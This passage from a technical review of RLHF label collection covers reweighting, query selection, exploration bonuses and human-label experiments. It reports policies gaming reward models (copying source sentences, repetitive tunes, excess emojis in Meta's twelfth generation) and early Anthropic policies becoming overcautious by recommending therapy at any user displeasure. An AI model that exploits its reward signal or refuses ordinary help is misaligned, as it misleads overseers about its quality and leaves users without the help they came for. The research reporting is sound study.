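where π is the current policy and ρ the starting model that wrote the responses. The weight measures how much likelier the current policy is to produce that pair. Multiplying each comparison's loss by w makes the expected loss equal to what it would be on fresh pairs from the current policy. The labeller's choice doesn't affect w, because people would judge the same pair the same way whichever model wrote it.

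Reweighting helps if the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, because the best fit then depends on which responses it will score. Ackermann and colleagues show that an unweighted reward model can fit the wrong responses well even with unlimited labelled responses from the starting model. In a small test with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units, reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

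Language models make the weights much harder to use. Averaged over the old comparisons, w always equals 1, but a few pairs can account for most of the total. To see how fast this gets worse, note that averaging w² over old pairs gives the same result as averaging w over new ones. The average of w over new pairs is at least e raised to the average of log w, and that average is twice the KL divergence, because each pair has two responses. Therefore

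variance of w ≥ e^(2·KL) − 1.

The variance is at least 6.4 at 1 nat, 22,000 at 5 nats and 485 million at 10 nats. Dividing the number of comparisons by the average of w² gives roughly how many equally weighted comparisons they are equivalent to. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs, which would be equivalent to at most 38,000 at 1 nat, at most 13 at 5 nats, and less than one beyond 6.3 nats.

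In the three-type example, about 4 of 200 comparisons from the starting model pair C with another type. The weights, about 7 for A–C pairs and 53 for B–C pairs, make those 4 count as much as the 64 that the trained policy would have supplied. But they are still only 4 human answers, and one labelling error on a B–C pair would count 53 times. If the original set contained no C, weighting could not add one, even though the weights are always defined in theory because every language model gives every response some probability.

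To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues cap the ratio at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001. No comparison can then have a weight above 1.0023, and even a pair that has become e^100 times rarer has a weight of about 0.9, so the result is close to unweighted training.

Even so, the full method improved the policies. A simulated labeller with 8 billion parameters provided the labels and judged the results. On summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the full method, averaged over three runs. The win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 64.9% to 79.8%, in single runs. Gains on chatbot tasks were smaller, about three percentage points.

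Reweighting probably explains little of this. The method also changes the KL penalty, measuring it at each stage from the latest policy instead of the original model. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only this change to the penalty scored 67.5%, and two stages of the full method scored 68.6%. The change to the penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 9 percentage points gained. It is equivalent to weakening the penalty, according to the formula for the best policy, although tuning the penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method. No experiment retrains the reward model on unweighted comparisons, so the remaining 1.1 points could come from the weights or from retraining.

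Ackermann and colleagues did not compare their method with one that collects new human labels. They tested a method that samples new responses from the policy and labels them by assuming that the policy's most common answer is better than its rarer ones. This did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests, so sampling new responses does not remove the need for new human judgements. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tries another correction, which adapts a reward model trained on old comparisons to the current policy's responses as the policy trains, and reports faster training.

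### Where varied responses come from

If the starting model can't write the responses a good policy would, another model may be able to. Rafailov and colleagues used about 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic, each ending in two responses from a large but unidentified language model and a label for the better one. Their model had only 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the preferred responses, which moved the starting model towards the labelled data, and then applied DPO. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers to be better than the responses people had preferred in the dataset.

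This works when a better model already exists. A developer with a small model can use a large model's responses for coverage, but a developer training the strongest model available has no such source except people who write good responses by hand. A public set also becomes less useful as starting models improve, because more of its comparisons are between responses that a new model would no longer write.

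*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise. The developer generates one batch of responses from the model about to be trained, has a judge compare them, and mixes the results with existing data before training begins. This is still one-shot labelling because the judge is not needed during training. The new batch covers what the model writes now, and the existing data may cover responses it has not yet learned to write.

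Recent arguments for fixed data mostly concern cost. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO because reinforcement learning with continual sampling is expensive for research agents, which are models that carry out long research tasks. The starting model makes several attempts at each task, and the two highest-scoring attempts are each paired with the two lowest, giving about 21,000 pairs after filtering. Scores replace human choices. The pairs have strong contrasts, but they cover only what the starting model already produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, finds fixed-data methods often easier and cheaper to run, but warns that a curated set may miss failures that appear only in the policy's own output.

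It is less certain whether fixed data also produce equally good policies. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends further work on fixed-data methods but acknowledges recent studies in which training on the current policy's samples often did better. Some of that advantage may come from the sampling rather than from new human labels, because PPO samples from the current policy even when its reward model is frozen.

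### When one set of labels should be enough

The case for labelling once is stronger when responses are easy to judge. If quality depends on a few features that already vary among the starting model's responses, as with positive sentiment, the reward model learns to recognise good responses even from comparisons of mediocre ones. One-shot and continuous labelling tied in 2019 on style tasks of this sort. In the theory for planned comparisons, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of features, so a judgement that depends on 100 features needs 100 times as many labels as one that depends on 10.

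Labelling once also works better when the policy stays close to the starting model, because reward-model errors then have less chance to grow and the old comparisons remain relevant. The developer can enforce this with a strong KL penalty, but that limits how much the policy improves, so a strong penalty suits a starting model that is already good.

A policy that has to move further from the starting model needs broader labelled data. The data should contain responses like those the finished policy will write, including bad ones that a reward model might wrongly score highly. The policy's distance from the starting model then matters less than its distance from the nearest labelled responses.

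After training, a developer can check whether one round of labelling was enough by having people compare a few hundred of the policy's responses. If the reward model predicts their choices about as well as people agree with one another, another large batch of labels is unlikely to correct much. This check can catch responses that the reward model overrates, but it will miss good ones that the policy no longer produces.

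## The case for selecting which responses to compare

A developer who labels in rounds can use the labels collected so far to identify which comparisons are no longer worth paying for, and choose others for the next batch. On one view, this is the main reason to label in rounds.

Plain on-policy sampling makes little use of this knowledge. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, and a labeller compares them even if they are nearly identical or one is obviously worse. With query selection, the policy writes many candidates and a rule picks the two that the labeller will see. The plans of Scheid and colleagues also pick pairs, but they are fixed before any labels are collected, so they have to spread labels over every way responses can differ. A rule that uses the labels collected so far can stop selecting responses that have already lost.

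### What another label could settle

Suppose a reward model gives Y a 50% chance of beating Y′. People may be evenly split between the two, in which case more labels will only confirm the split. Or the reward model may have been trained on too few similar responses to predict which one people prefer. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and a single predicted probability doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

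An epistemic neural network separates them by giving many plausible scores for one response. It takes an extra random input z and outputs r(x, y | z). Each value of z gives a complete reward model that fits the labels collected so far. These models agree where the labels determine the score and differ elsewhere.

Three such estimates of the probability that Y beats Y′ might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Both sets average 0.5, so a rule that selects pairs whose average is near 0.5 would treat them the same.

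If a labeller picks Y from the first pair, the estimate of 0.8 gave that choice four times the probability that the estimate of 0.2 did. If the three estimates had equal weight before, Bayes' rule changes their weights to 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the average prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If the labeller had picked Y′, it would have fallen to 0.38. For the second pair, every estimate gave the choice the same probability, so the weights stay equal and the prediction stays at 0.5 whichever response the labeller picks. The expected information gain is 0.19 bits from the first query and zero from the second, so only the first is worth labelling.

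This reasoning depends on the quality of the estimates. Three estimates may also agree on 0.5 because they share the same error, in which case the rule will skip a pair that it should have queried.

### Picking two responses out of a hundred

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for selecting responses. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano generated 100 candidates, a rule chose two, and a simulated labeller picked the better one. The researchers updated the reward model after every 32 comparisons. Their epistemic neural network consisted of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of the response as input, and z determined which of the ten was used. A penalty kept each network near its random starting weights, so the networks stayed different wherever the labels did not force them to agree.

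One rule, infomax, calculates the probability of each possible choice under many values of z and queries the pair for which this probability varies most. In the example above, the variance is 0.09 for the first pair and zero for the second. Double Thompson sampling instead draws a random value of z and takes the response that the model scores highest with that value, then does the same with another random z. If both draws give the same response, it draws again up to 30 times, then picks the second response at random if they still match.

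The rules can disagree, as these scores for four responses under three equally likely estimates show.

| Response | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Infomax compares R with S because estimates of the probability that R wins range from 0.12 to 0.88. But every estimate ranks both below P and Q, so the comparison will not help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling always compares P with Q because every estimate ranks one of them highest.

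In the experiments, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept seeking information whether or not the information was useful. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the win rate that random pairs achieved after 30,000. However, it needed more generated text, roughly 300,000 candidate responses compared with 60,000 for random pairs.

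The language model never changed in this experiment. The researchers measured quality with best-of-n sampling at n = 100, which moves the policy at most 3.6 nats from its starting point. The tenfold saving is therefore relative to random pairs from the starting model, and some of it could come simply from labelling better responses.

Boltzmann exploration, another rule in the same experiment, uses a single reward model and favours responses with high scores. It worked best when it chose almost only the top-scoring candidates, which makes it close to sampling from the improved policy. It was the best rule without uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling, which uses them, needed far fewer comparisons to reach the same quality. So uncertainty estimates added a substantial benefit beyond that of on-policy sampling.

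The exact size of the saving is less certain. Training used only the latest 3,200 comparisons, so the reward model trained on random pairs was no longer being trained on most of its 30,000 labels, while double Thompson sampling could still use nearly all of its roughly 3,000. The win rates also levelled off, so a small difference in quality corresponds to many more labels. Finally, the simulated labeller followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which the learner also assumed.

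A rule can choose prompts as well as responses. Li and colleagues analyse a learner that selects both, and prove that its shortfall in reward after T comparisons is at most on the order of

d · √(κ/T).

Here d is again the number of features, and κ is large if some responses are much better than others. The bound has no coverage term, so the learner does not depend on a lucky initial dataset. But the number of labels it needs depends on d and the allowed shortfall in the same way as for Zhan and colleagues, who collected every pair before labelling, so this bound does not show that waiting for answers helps either. Waiting also takes more computation, which grows faster than T² if the learner refits on all its data after each label. Li and colleagues make the computation proportional to T by updating on each label once and then discarding it.

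### Exploration bonuses

No selection rule can pick a response that isn't among the candidates. In the earlier example of an underrated response, the policy wrote the best type about once in 12,000 attempts, so a batch of 100 candidates would contain it less than 1% of the time. Exploration bonuses address this by changing the policy so that it writes responses it has rarely tried.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, first prove that such a change can be necessary. They consider DPO in rounds, with both responses sampled from the current policy and only two responses to choose between. If the starting model rarely gives the better one, then with constant probability every policy stays well short of the best for at least

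½ · e^(1/(8β))

comparisons, where β is the KL penalty. That is about 134,000 comparisons at β = 0.01 but only 32 at β = 0.03, so the result matters mainly when the penalty is very weak and the policy is free to move a long way.

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss(π) = DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ | x).

In each pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, comes from the starting model. Minimising the extra term makes the starting model's typical responses less probable, leaving more probability for others. This is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning in which the learner acts on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. If that estimate is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the next labels will show the error.

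XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead of the starting model's coverage. Coverability measures how well the best single source of responses could cover every policy under consideration. In the two-response example, it is at most 2 however rarely the starting model writes the better response, because a source that gives each response half the time covers any policy. The guarantee applies to the number of comparisons, not to the work of finding the optimistic policy, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as β shrinks.

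Researchers tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with another model supplying the labels. Its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without XPO's exploration bonus. On Arena-Hard, the rates were 27.2% and 24.9%. But the researchers warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift such win rates by three or four percentage points, which is more than either gain.

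### Comparisons that one side always wins

XPO's bound also contains the factor e^(4R), where R is the range of the true reward. At R = 5, this factor alone is about 485 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this exponential dependence on R to the pairs that labellers see.

Suppose two new responses have true rewards of 8 and 9, and the starting model's usual response has a reward of 0. Against the usual response, the first loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 8,000, so a labeller would have to make thousands of comparisons to tell which is better. If the two new responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to identify it. If a method always draws one response from the starting model, the policy therefore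 learns little more once it reliably beats that model.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, makes two changes. Its bonus rewards optimism about the probability of winning against a fixed opponent, rather than optimism about the reward itself. A probability cannot exceed one, so an extreme reward can't dominate the bonus. And after each stage of training, the newly trained policy becomes the opponent. Even a weak opponent is good enough to teach the policy to beat it by a constant margin, so about R stages bring the opponent close to the best policy, and from then on the comparisons are close enough to be informative. The number of comparisons needed is on the order of

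d · R⁷ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. R⁷ is 78,125 at R = 5, still a large number but far below 485 million. The proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features and that the KL penalty is very weak.

On prompts like those used in training, with the same model as labeller and judge, the win rates after three rounds were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for plain DPO. The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2, which used a different model as judge, with win rates of 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1% respectively. Chen and colleagues give the AlpacaEval 2 comparison less weight because a developer would normally train and evaluate with the same kind of judge. Sampling new responses for the full bonus was too slow, so they dropped part of it. The part they kept encourages slightly longer responses.

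Their test of where the second response should come from is more useful to a developer. They ran plain DPO in rounds. After three rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one of the two came from the starting model. Ordinary on-policy sampling already avoids many lopsided pairs, since both responses improve together.

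However, a bonus can make on-policy pairs uninformative. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with one good response and two equally bad ones. It analyses a method by Cen and colleagues whose bonus favours responses that are uncertain relative to a fixed benchmark. If the benchmark is the good response and no labeller has seen it yet, the bad responses are the uncertain ones, so the bonus makes the policy write them. Labellers then compare the two bad responses, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With at least 16% probability, the policy remains stuck for e^(R/β)/2 comparisons, or about 11,000 if R is ten times β.

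Li and Yan also construct an example in which pairing the current policy with the starting model, as XPO does, can do harm. It resembles the example with rewards of 0, 8 and 9, but the proven harm is much smaller, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

One proposal is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure the bonus against the current policy, so that the labels address the same uncertainty that the bonus responds to. With this method, the total loss in reward over T comparisons provably grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential dependence on any parameter. For β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, so the average loss per comparison falls almost as fast as 1/√T. But the proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and part of the bound grows with the square of the list's length, so it can't be applied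 directly to open-ended text.

### Bonuses based on past comparisons

The bonuses described so far don't account for which kinds of response labellers have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that does, called DEPO, in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DEPO represents each response by 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal state. It applies the uncertainty measure from the coverage section, √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), to each pair and updates Σ as labels arrive. A pair gets a larger bonus if its responses differ in a direction that few earlier comparisons covered.

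The bonus should in theory shrink as the data grow, but in practice Zhang and colleagues rescale it so that a typical pair receives about the same bonus in every round. Only the relative uncertainty of different pairs therefore matters. Their proven bound can improve when the comparisons happen to be varied, but it still grows exponentially with the size of the reward.

They repeated the three-round experiment with the same base model and labelling model as Chen and colleagues.

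| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO in rounds | 72.5% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% |
| Bonus of Chen and colleagues | 73.2% | 40.1% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% |

DEPO's comparisons were also more varied. The ten most common directions of difference accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% under plain DPO. On programming problems, where the labels came from running the code on test cases, DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium problems and plain DPO solved 14.5%. The difference on hard problems was only one percentage point.

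These win rates give a rough estimate of how many labels DEPO saved. On prompts like those in training, plain DPO gained 5.9 percentage points in its third round, and DEPO finished 1.6 points ahead. At that pace, plain DPO would have needed about a quarter of a round more to catch up, or 9% more labels in total. The true saving is larger if plain DPO's gains were slowing down, but still far below the tenfold saving from double Thompson sampling.

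A likely reason is that bonuses influence the labels only indirectly. They change the policy, which changes the mix of responses, but labellers still compare whatever the policy writes. Double Thompson sampling, by contrast, chose each pair from 100 candidate responses. With three large rounds, a bonus also has only two chances to affect what labellers see, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues updated their reward model nearly a hundred times over 3,000 comparisons.

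### When the uncertainty estimates are poor

The main evidence against query selection comes from real human labels. In 2022 Gleave and Irving tested it on comparisons of summaries that people had already labelled. They trained several 417-million-parameter reward models from one language model. They gave each model a new, randomly initialised final layer and trained all its weights on a different random half of the labels. At each step they used a rule to choose one of 16 comparisons and revealed its human label, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

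No rule did significantly better than choosing at random. That included maximum variance, a form of Thompson sampling, and querying the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%. The failure of the last rule fits the example with three estimates, because a near-even prediction often means that people disagree. Gleave and Irving believe that such disagreement outweighed the other causes of near-even predictions. The failure of the other two rules was more surprising. Maximum variance is close to the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which saved labels on about three quarters of their Atari and robotics tasks.

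To find the cause, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew. They could then check whether the reward models disagreed most where their predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect, although the average predictions were well calibrated. They suspect that reward models copied from one language model stay too similar to each other. If they are right, starting from a trained language model greatly reduces the number of labels needed but also gives every reward model the same biases, and disagreement between the models can't reveal a mistake they all share.

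Dwaracherla and colleagues also built their networks on a single language model, and still found a large benefit. They checked their uncertainty estimates by predicting several labels together, which is a stricter test than predicting one at a time. In the earlier example, both pairs give Y a 50% chance of winning one comparison, but the chance that Y wins two in a row is 31% for the pair with estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 25% for the other pair. The epistemic network predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model and predicted them jointly much better, so the differences among its estimates were informative.

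The two experiments differ in several other ways that favour the later one. Choosing two responses out of 100 allows 4,950 pairs, while Gleave and Irving's rules had 16 to choose from, and they note that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of selection. They also measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, most of which don't involve the best responses. Double Thompson sampling is designed to neglect poor responses, so it could do badly on that measure and still produce a better policy.

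The later results have their own weakness, because all their labels came from models or from running code. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which combined selection with continuous labelling, also used a simulated labeller. Gleave and Irving's negative result with human labels therefore still stands for the method they tried, and the newer estimates have not yet been tested with human labels. A developer who already has a set of human comparisons could run that test without collecting new ones by hiding the labels, using a selection rule to choose a few thousand to reveal, and training one reward model on those and another on the same number chosen at random.

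## Do repeated rounds save labels? Experiments with human labellers

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs and simulated labellers. Real labellers disagree with one another, take shortcuts, and join and leave during a project, so a saving found in simulation may shrink or disappear with people. A fair test with people is also expensive because it needs two equally large sets of labels, but Ziegler and colleagues paid for both sets in 2019.

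### Equal budgets for summaries and stories

Their GPT-2 model had 774 million parameters. It summarised Reddit posts in one task (TL;DR) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in another. For each task they trained one policy on 60,000 one-shot comparisons and three more on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 continuous comparisons. To compare two policies, they showed three labellers a summary from each policy for each of 1,024 articles and counted the majority's choice.

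With 60,000 comparisons on each side, continuous labelling won 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on the news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, which doesn't match its table of results. Testing on a different sample of articles would probably change these figures by at most about three percentage points.

Luck in training is a bigger worry, since each policy comes from a single run. On TL;DR, the policy trained on 60,000 continuous comparisons won only 40% of the time against the one trained on 30,000. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so luck probably shifted that result by ten points or more. Continuous labelling's win rate against one-shot labelling was 14 or 15 points above 50%, which is not much larger than that shift, though luck is less likely to produce the same gap on both tasks.

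Measuring how many labels a schedule saves requires comparing policies trained on the smaller continuous sets with the one-shot policy, since a win with equal labels does not show the size of the saving. Ziegler and colleagues did not publish that comparison, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate from the results they did publish. On TL;DR, the policy trained with 30,000 continuous comparisons had 1.5 to 1 odds of beating the one trained with 60,000, which had 1.78 to 1 odds of beating the one-shot policy. Multiplying these gives the 30,000-comparison policy estimated odds of 2.67 to 1 of beating the one-shot policy, or a win rate of 73%.

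| Comparisons used | TL;DR: win rate against one-shot | TL;DR: ROUGE | News: win rate against one-shot | News: ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 continuous | 32% (estimate) | 10.1 | 68% (estimate) | 29.6 |
| 30,000 continuous | 73% (estimate) | 11.0 | 53% (estimate) | 27.0 |
| 60,000 continuous | 64% | 11.2 | 65% | 28.7 |
| 60,000 one-shot | – | 11.1 | – | 25.6 |

By these estimates, 30,000 continuous comparisons did at least as well as 60,000 one-shot comparisons on both tasks, which halves the number of labels. With 15,000, continuous collection still did at least as well on news but clearly worse on TL;DR. ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, shows the same difference between tasks. However, Ziegler and colleagues warn that even the three-point ROUGE gap between the two 60,000-label policies on news may be largely noise. The policy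 trained on the smallest continuous set also had the best ROUGE score on news, which is hard to explain except by luck. The results are consistent with a twofold saving in labels, but also with a much smaller or larger one.

It is also unclear what the labellers were rewarding. The policy trained on 60,000 continuously collected comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of TL;DR posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do. Continuous labelling may therefore have done better partly because it gave the policy more chances to learn to copy.

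Copying kept most of the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 from each task and found 26 and 29 accurate. They describe the one-shot policy's TL;DR summaries as often inaccurate but give no count, so it is unclear how much of the 64% reflects better summaries.

Two details of the continuous runs make it less certain why they did better. Some of their labels came from progress checks, in which labellers saw two responses from the starting model alongside two from the current policy, so the labels were not all on-policy. The researchers also gave the reward model a new random final layer each time they retrained it. Its mistakes probably changed a little with each retraining, which may have made them harder to exploit even without new labels. A run that retrained the reward model on old labels alone would have tested this. However, label quality was harder to control in the continuous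 runs, so poor labels may have reduced their advantage.

Continuous and one-shot labelling performed almost equally well on two easier tasks. The model continued excerpts from books, and labellers picked the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. With 5,000 comparisons each, the schedules tied on positive sentiment, and continuous labelling won 52% to 48% on descriptiveness. But one-shot labelling with 20,000 comparisons was hardly better than with 5,000, winning 52% of the time on one task and 53% on the other. If four times as many labels make so little difference, a better schedule has little room to help. Quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000 comparisons, where the researchers did not compare the schedules.

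On sentiment, where the result was a tie, one-shot labels guided the policies well even though those policies moved about 10 nats from the starting model. So a large distance from the starting model doesn't by itself make early labels useless. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style may need very little data, citing earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from a few labels.

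### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Continuous labelling was hard to run, and Ziegler and colleagues planned to use batched rounds next. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a batched system at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked the more helpful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there.

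Crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness in three stages. They first made 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to select responses, usually the best of 16, for another 52,000 comparisons. The last 22,000 covered responses from fully trained policies. About once a week for five weeks, the researchers replaced these policies, retraining the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data so far.

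The final reward model gave higher scores to responses from the later stages, which filled the top of the range. It also predicted people's choices less well there. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74% for the first stage, 70% for the second and 67% for the third. One would expect both results if crowdworkers were increasingly choosing between two good responses. But the rise in scores is partly circular. The researchers had trained the later policies to score well on earlier reward models, which shared most of their labels with the final one, so high scores would be likely even if people saw no improvement.

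Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three stages to an earlier policy trained on the first two. But the newer policy had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text. The extra data probably mattered least. In a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness labels, the reward model's accuracy rises by 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 20% more data would add only about 0.3 percentage points. The better settings are harder to rule out as an explanation for the preference.

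Bai and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with equal-sized datasets and identical settings. They trained one policy on the 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another on an even mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Elo scores at several points during training showed that crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. In a training set of the same size, comparisons of a better policy's responses were therefore more useful.

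This doesn't quite show that repeated rounds save labels, because the mixture depended on labels outside it. The researchers used a reward model trained on all 44,000 first-stage comparisons to select the second-stage responses, and policies trained on even more labels to write the third-stage responses. In total they collected 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. A developer who could collect only 44,000 would have to start the second stage with a reward model trained on 15,000, and would label responses from weaker policies. The loss might be small, since by the fitted formula that reward model would be about 1.6 percentage points less accurate, but no one ran the experiment with only 44,000 labels in total.

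Other things changed between the stages too. Bai and colleagues think the crowdworkers probably got better during the project, so the mixture may have contained better judgements as well as better responses. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, and people may ask different things of a better model. Finally, the mixture combined data from two later stages, one that picked the best of 16 responses and one that retrained the policy weekly. The first takes no policy training, and if it provided most of the benefit, the weekly retraining added little.

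Even after five weeks of fresh labels, the final reward model overestimated how much people would like its policy. A large part of the error arose because the researchers had scored the policy on single replies at the end of conversations that earlier models had taken part in, while the crowdworkers who judged it talked with the new policies from the start. Fresh labels therefore have to cover changes in the context as well as in the responses.

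Another limit is that new labels can correct a policy only if labellers see the better behaviour and are told to choose it. To collect harmlessness labels, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses and pick the more harmful of the two at each turn. Some early policies became overcautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More rounds of the same labels would probably not have helped, because each conversation continued from the worse response and so rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

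### Twenty-three rounds with one labeller

Anthropic collected tens of thousands of comparisons in each stage. With far fewer, repeated rounds may not help at all. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* (Gwern Branwen, 2019–2020) describes an attempt to improve a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation. Branwen used the code that OpenAI had released with the 2019 experiments and did all the labelling himself.

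In each round, he trained a reward model on his ratings so far, trained the policy against it, and then rated tunes the policy had written during that training. He listened to about ten seconds of each tune, or 20 seconds per pair, and could rate about 200 pairs before he needed a break. After 23 rounds and more than 40 hours of listening, he had 7,429 comparisons (counting each tie as two), an average of 323 per round.

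In a blind test, the trained policy's tunes beat those of Branwen's starting model in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (he gives 46%). With so few comparisons, the true win rate could be from about 38% to 51%, so training had either made the tunes slightly worse or left them about the same. Branwen had begun with poetry as well, but dropped it after a few rounds because the poems took too long to judge.

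Branwen thinks the most likely cause was too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's tasks had needed up to 60,000. The style tasks had needed only 5,000, but those labellers chose among four continuations of the same text. Each choice could supply up to two bits, for a total of 10,000, compared with at most 7,429 from Branwen's pairs. Branwen also compared whole tunes that had nothing in common. When two tunes share an opening, a preference is evidence about the part that differs, but when everything differs, the reward model has little evidence of what made one better. He now thinks that using shared openings would have made each rating much more informative.

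His other explanations concern how he ran the experiment. He set the training parameters by intuition and did not search for better ones. He also had a script rate tunes that failed to play or matched a list of known faults. By the end, the script had added about 18,000 ratings to his own, and he suspects that the reward model learned to spot broken notation instead of good music.

The automatic ratings did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model either. Run after run collapsed into tunes that repeated the same few notes. Branwen added these patterns to his list of faults so that such tunes would lose comparisons in the next round, but the policy found other repetitive patterns. He had weakened the KL penalty, but restoring it only changed how the collapse happened. The reward model did not learn to penalise repetition in general, so each round removed only the patterns already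 in its training data.

Branwen never trained a policy on labels collected all at once, so his result can't show whether rating 7,429 pairs at the start would have worked better. But it shows that many rounds don't make up for a reward model that generalises poorly.

### Fifteen generations at Meta

Branwen's rounds ended in early 2020, when language models were much weaker. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger loop that Meta ran with models based on Llama 3.1. The models play characters that users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 generations of these models between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

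Each generation began with conversations with the model then in use. The team filtered them for privacy and safety, picked a varied sample, and had labellers compare responses. In static chat, labellers judged the last reply in a finished conversation. In interactive chat, they talked to the character themselves and judged each reply as it came. The team then trained a reward model on all comparisons so far, used it to train the next policy, and tested that policy on live traffic before releasing it.

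Before the launch, the policies improved in small steps, with labellers preferring each new generation to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. These gains added up to a rise in the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 37.4% for the third generation to 46.2% for the seventh. After the launch, the team compared each new generation with the existing model in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight new models increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them once they started.

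If new generations were no better than old ones, at least seven of eight would come out ahead by chance only about 4% of the time, so the process probably worked. But fresh labels were only one part of that process. The ninth generation could also create images, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, and the team later switched to a training algorithm that added 1.5% in a separate test. Engagement also differs from response quality, because people may spend longer with a character for reasons that a careful labeller would not reward.

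The exception, the twelfth generation, shows that overoptimisation can still happen within a round that uses recent labels. The reward model scored this policy's responses higher than the previous model's on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The policy also used far too many emojis. The team changed the labelling guidelines and the mix of training data, and the next three generations used fewer. The team also capped the acceptable reward-model win rate at 65%. Another round of labels helped to fix the problem, but people had to notice it first.

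### How reward models age

To see how well a reward model stays accurate on later data, Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons collected from September to December 2024. Each model had trained on all the batches up to its own date. The table shows how often each model picked the response that labellers had chosen in static chat.

| Reward model trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
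|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
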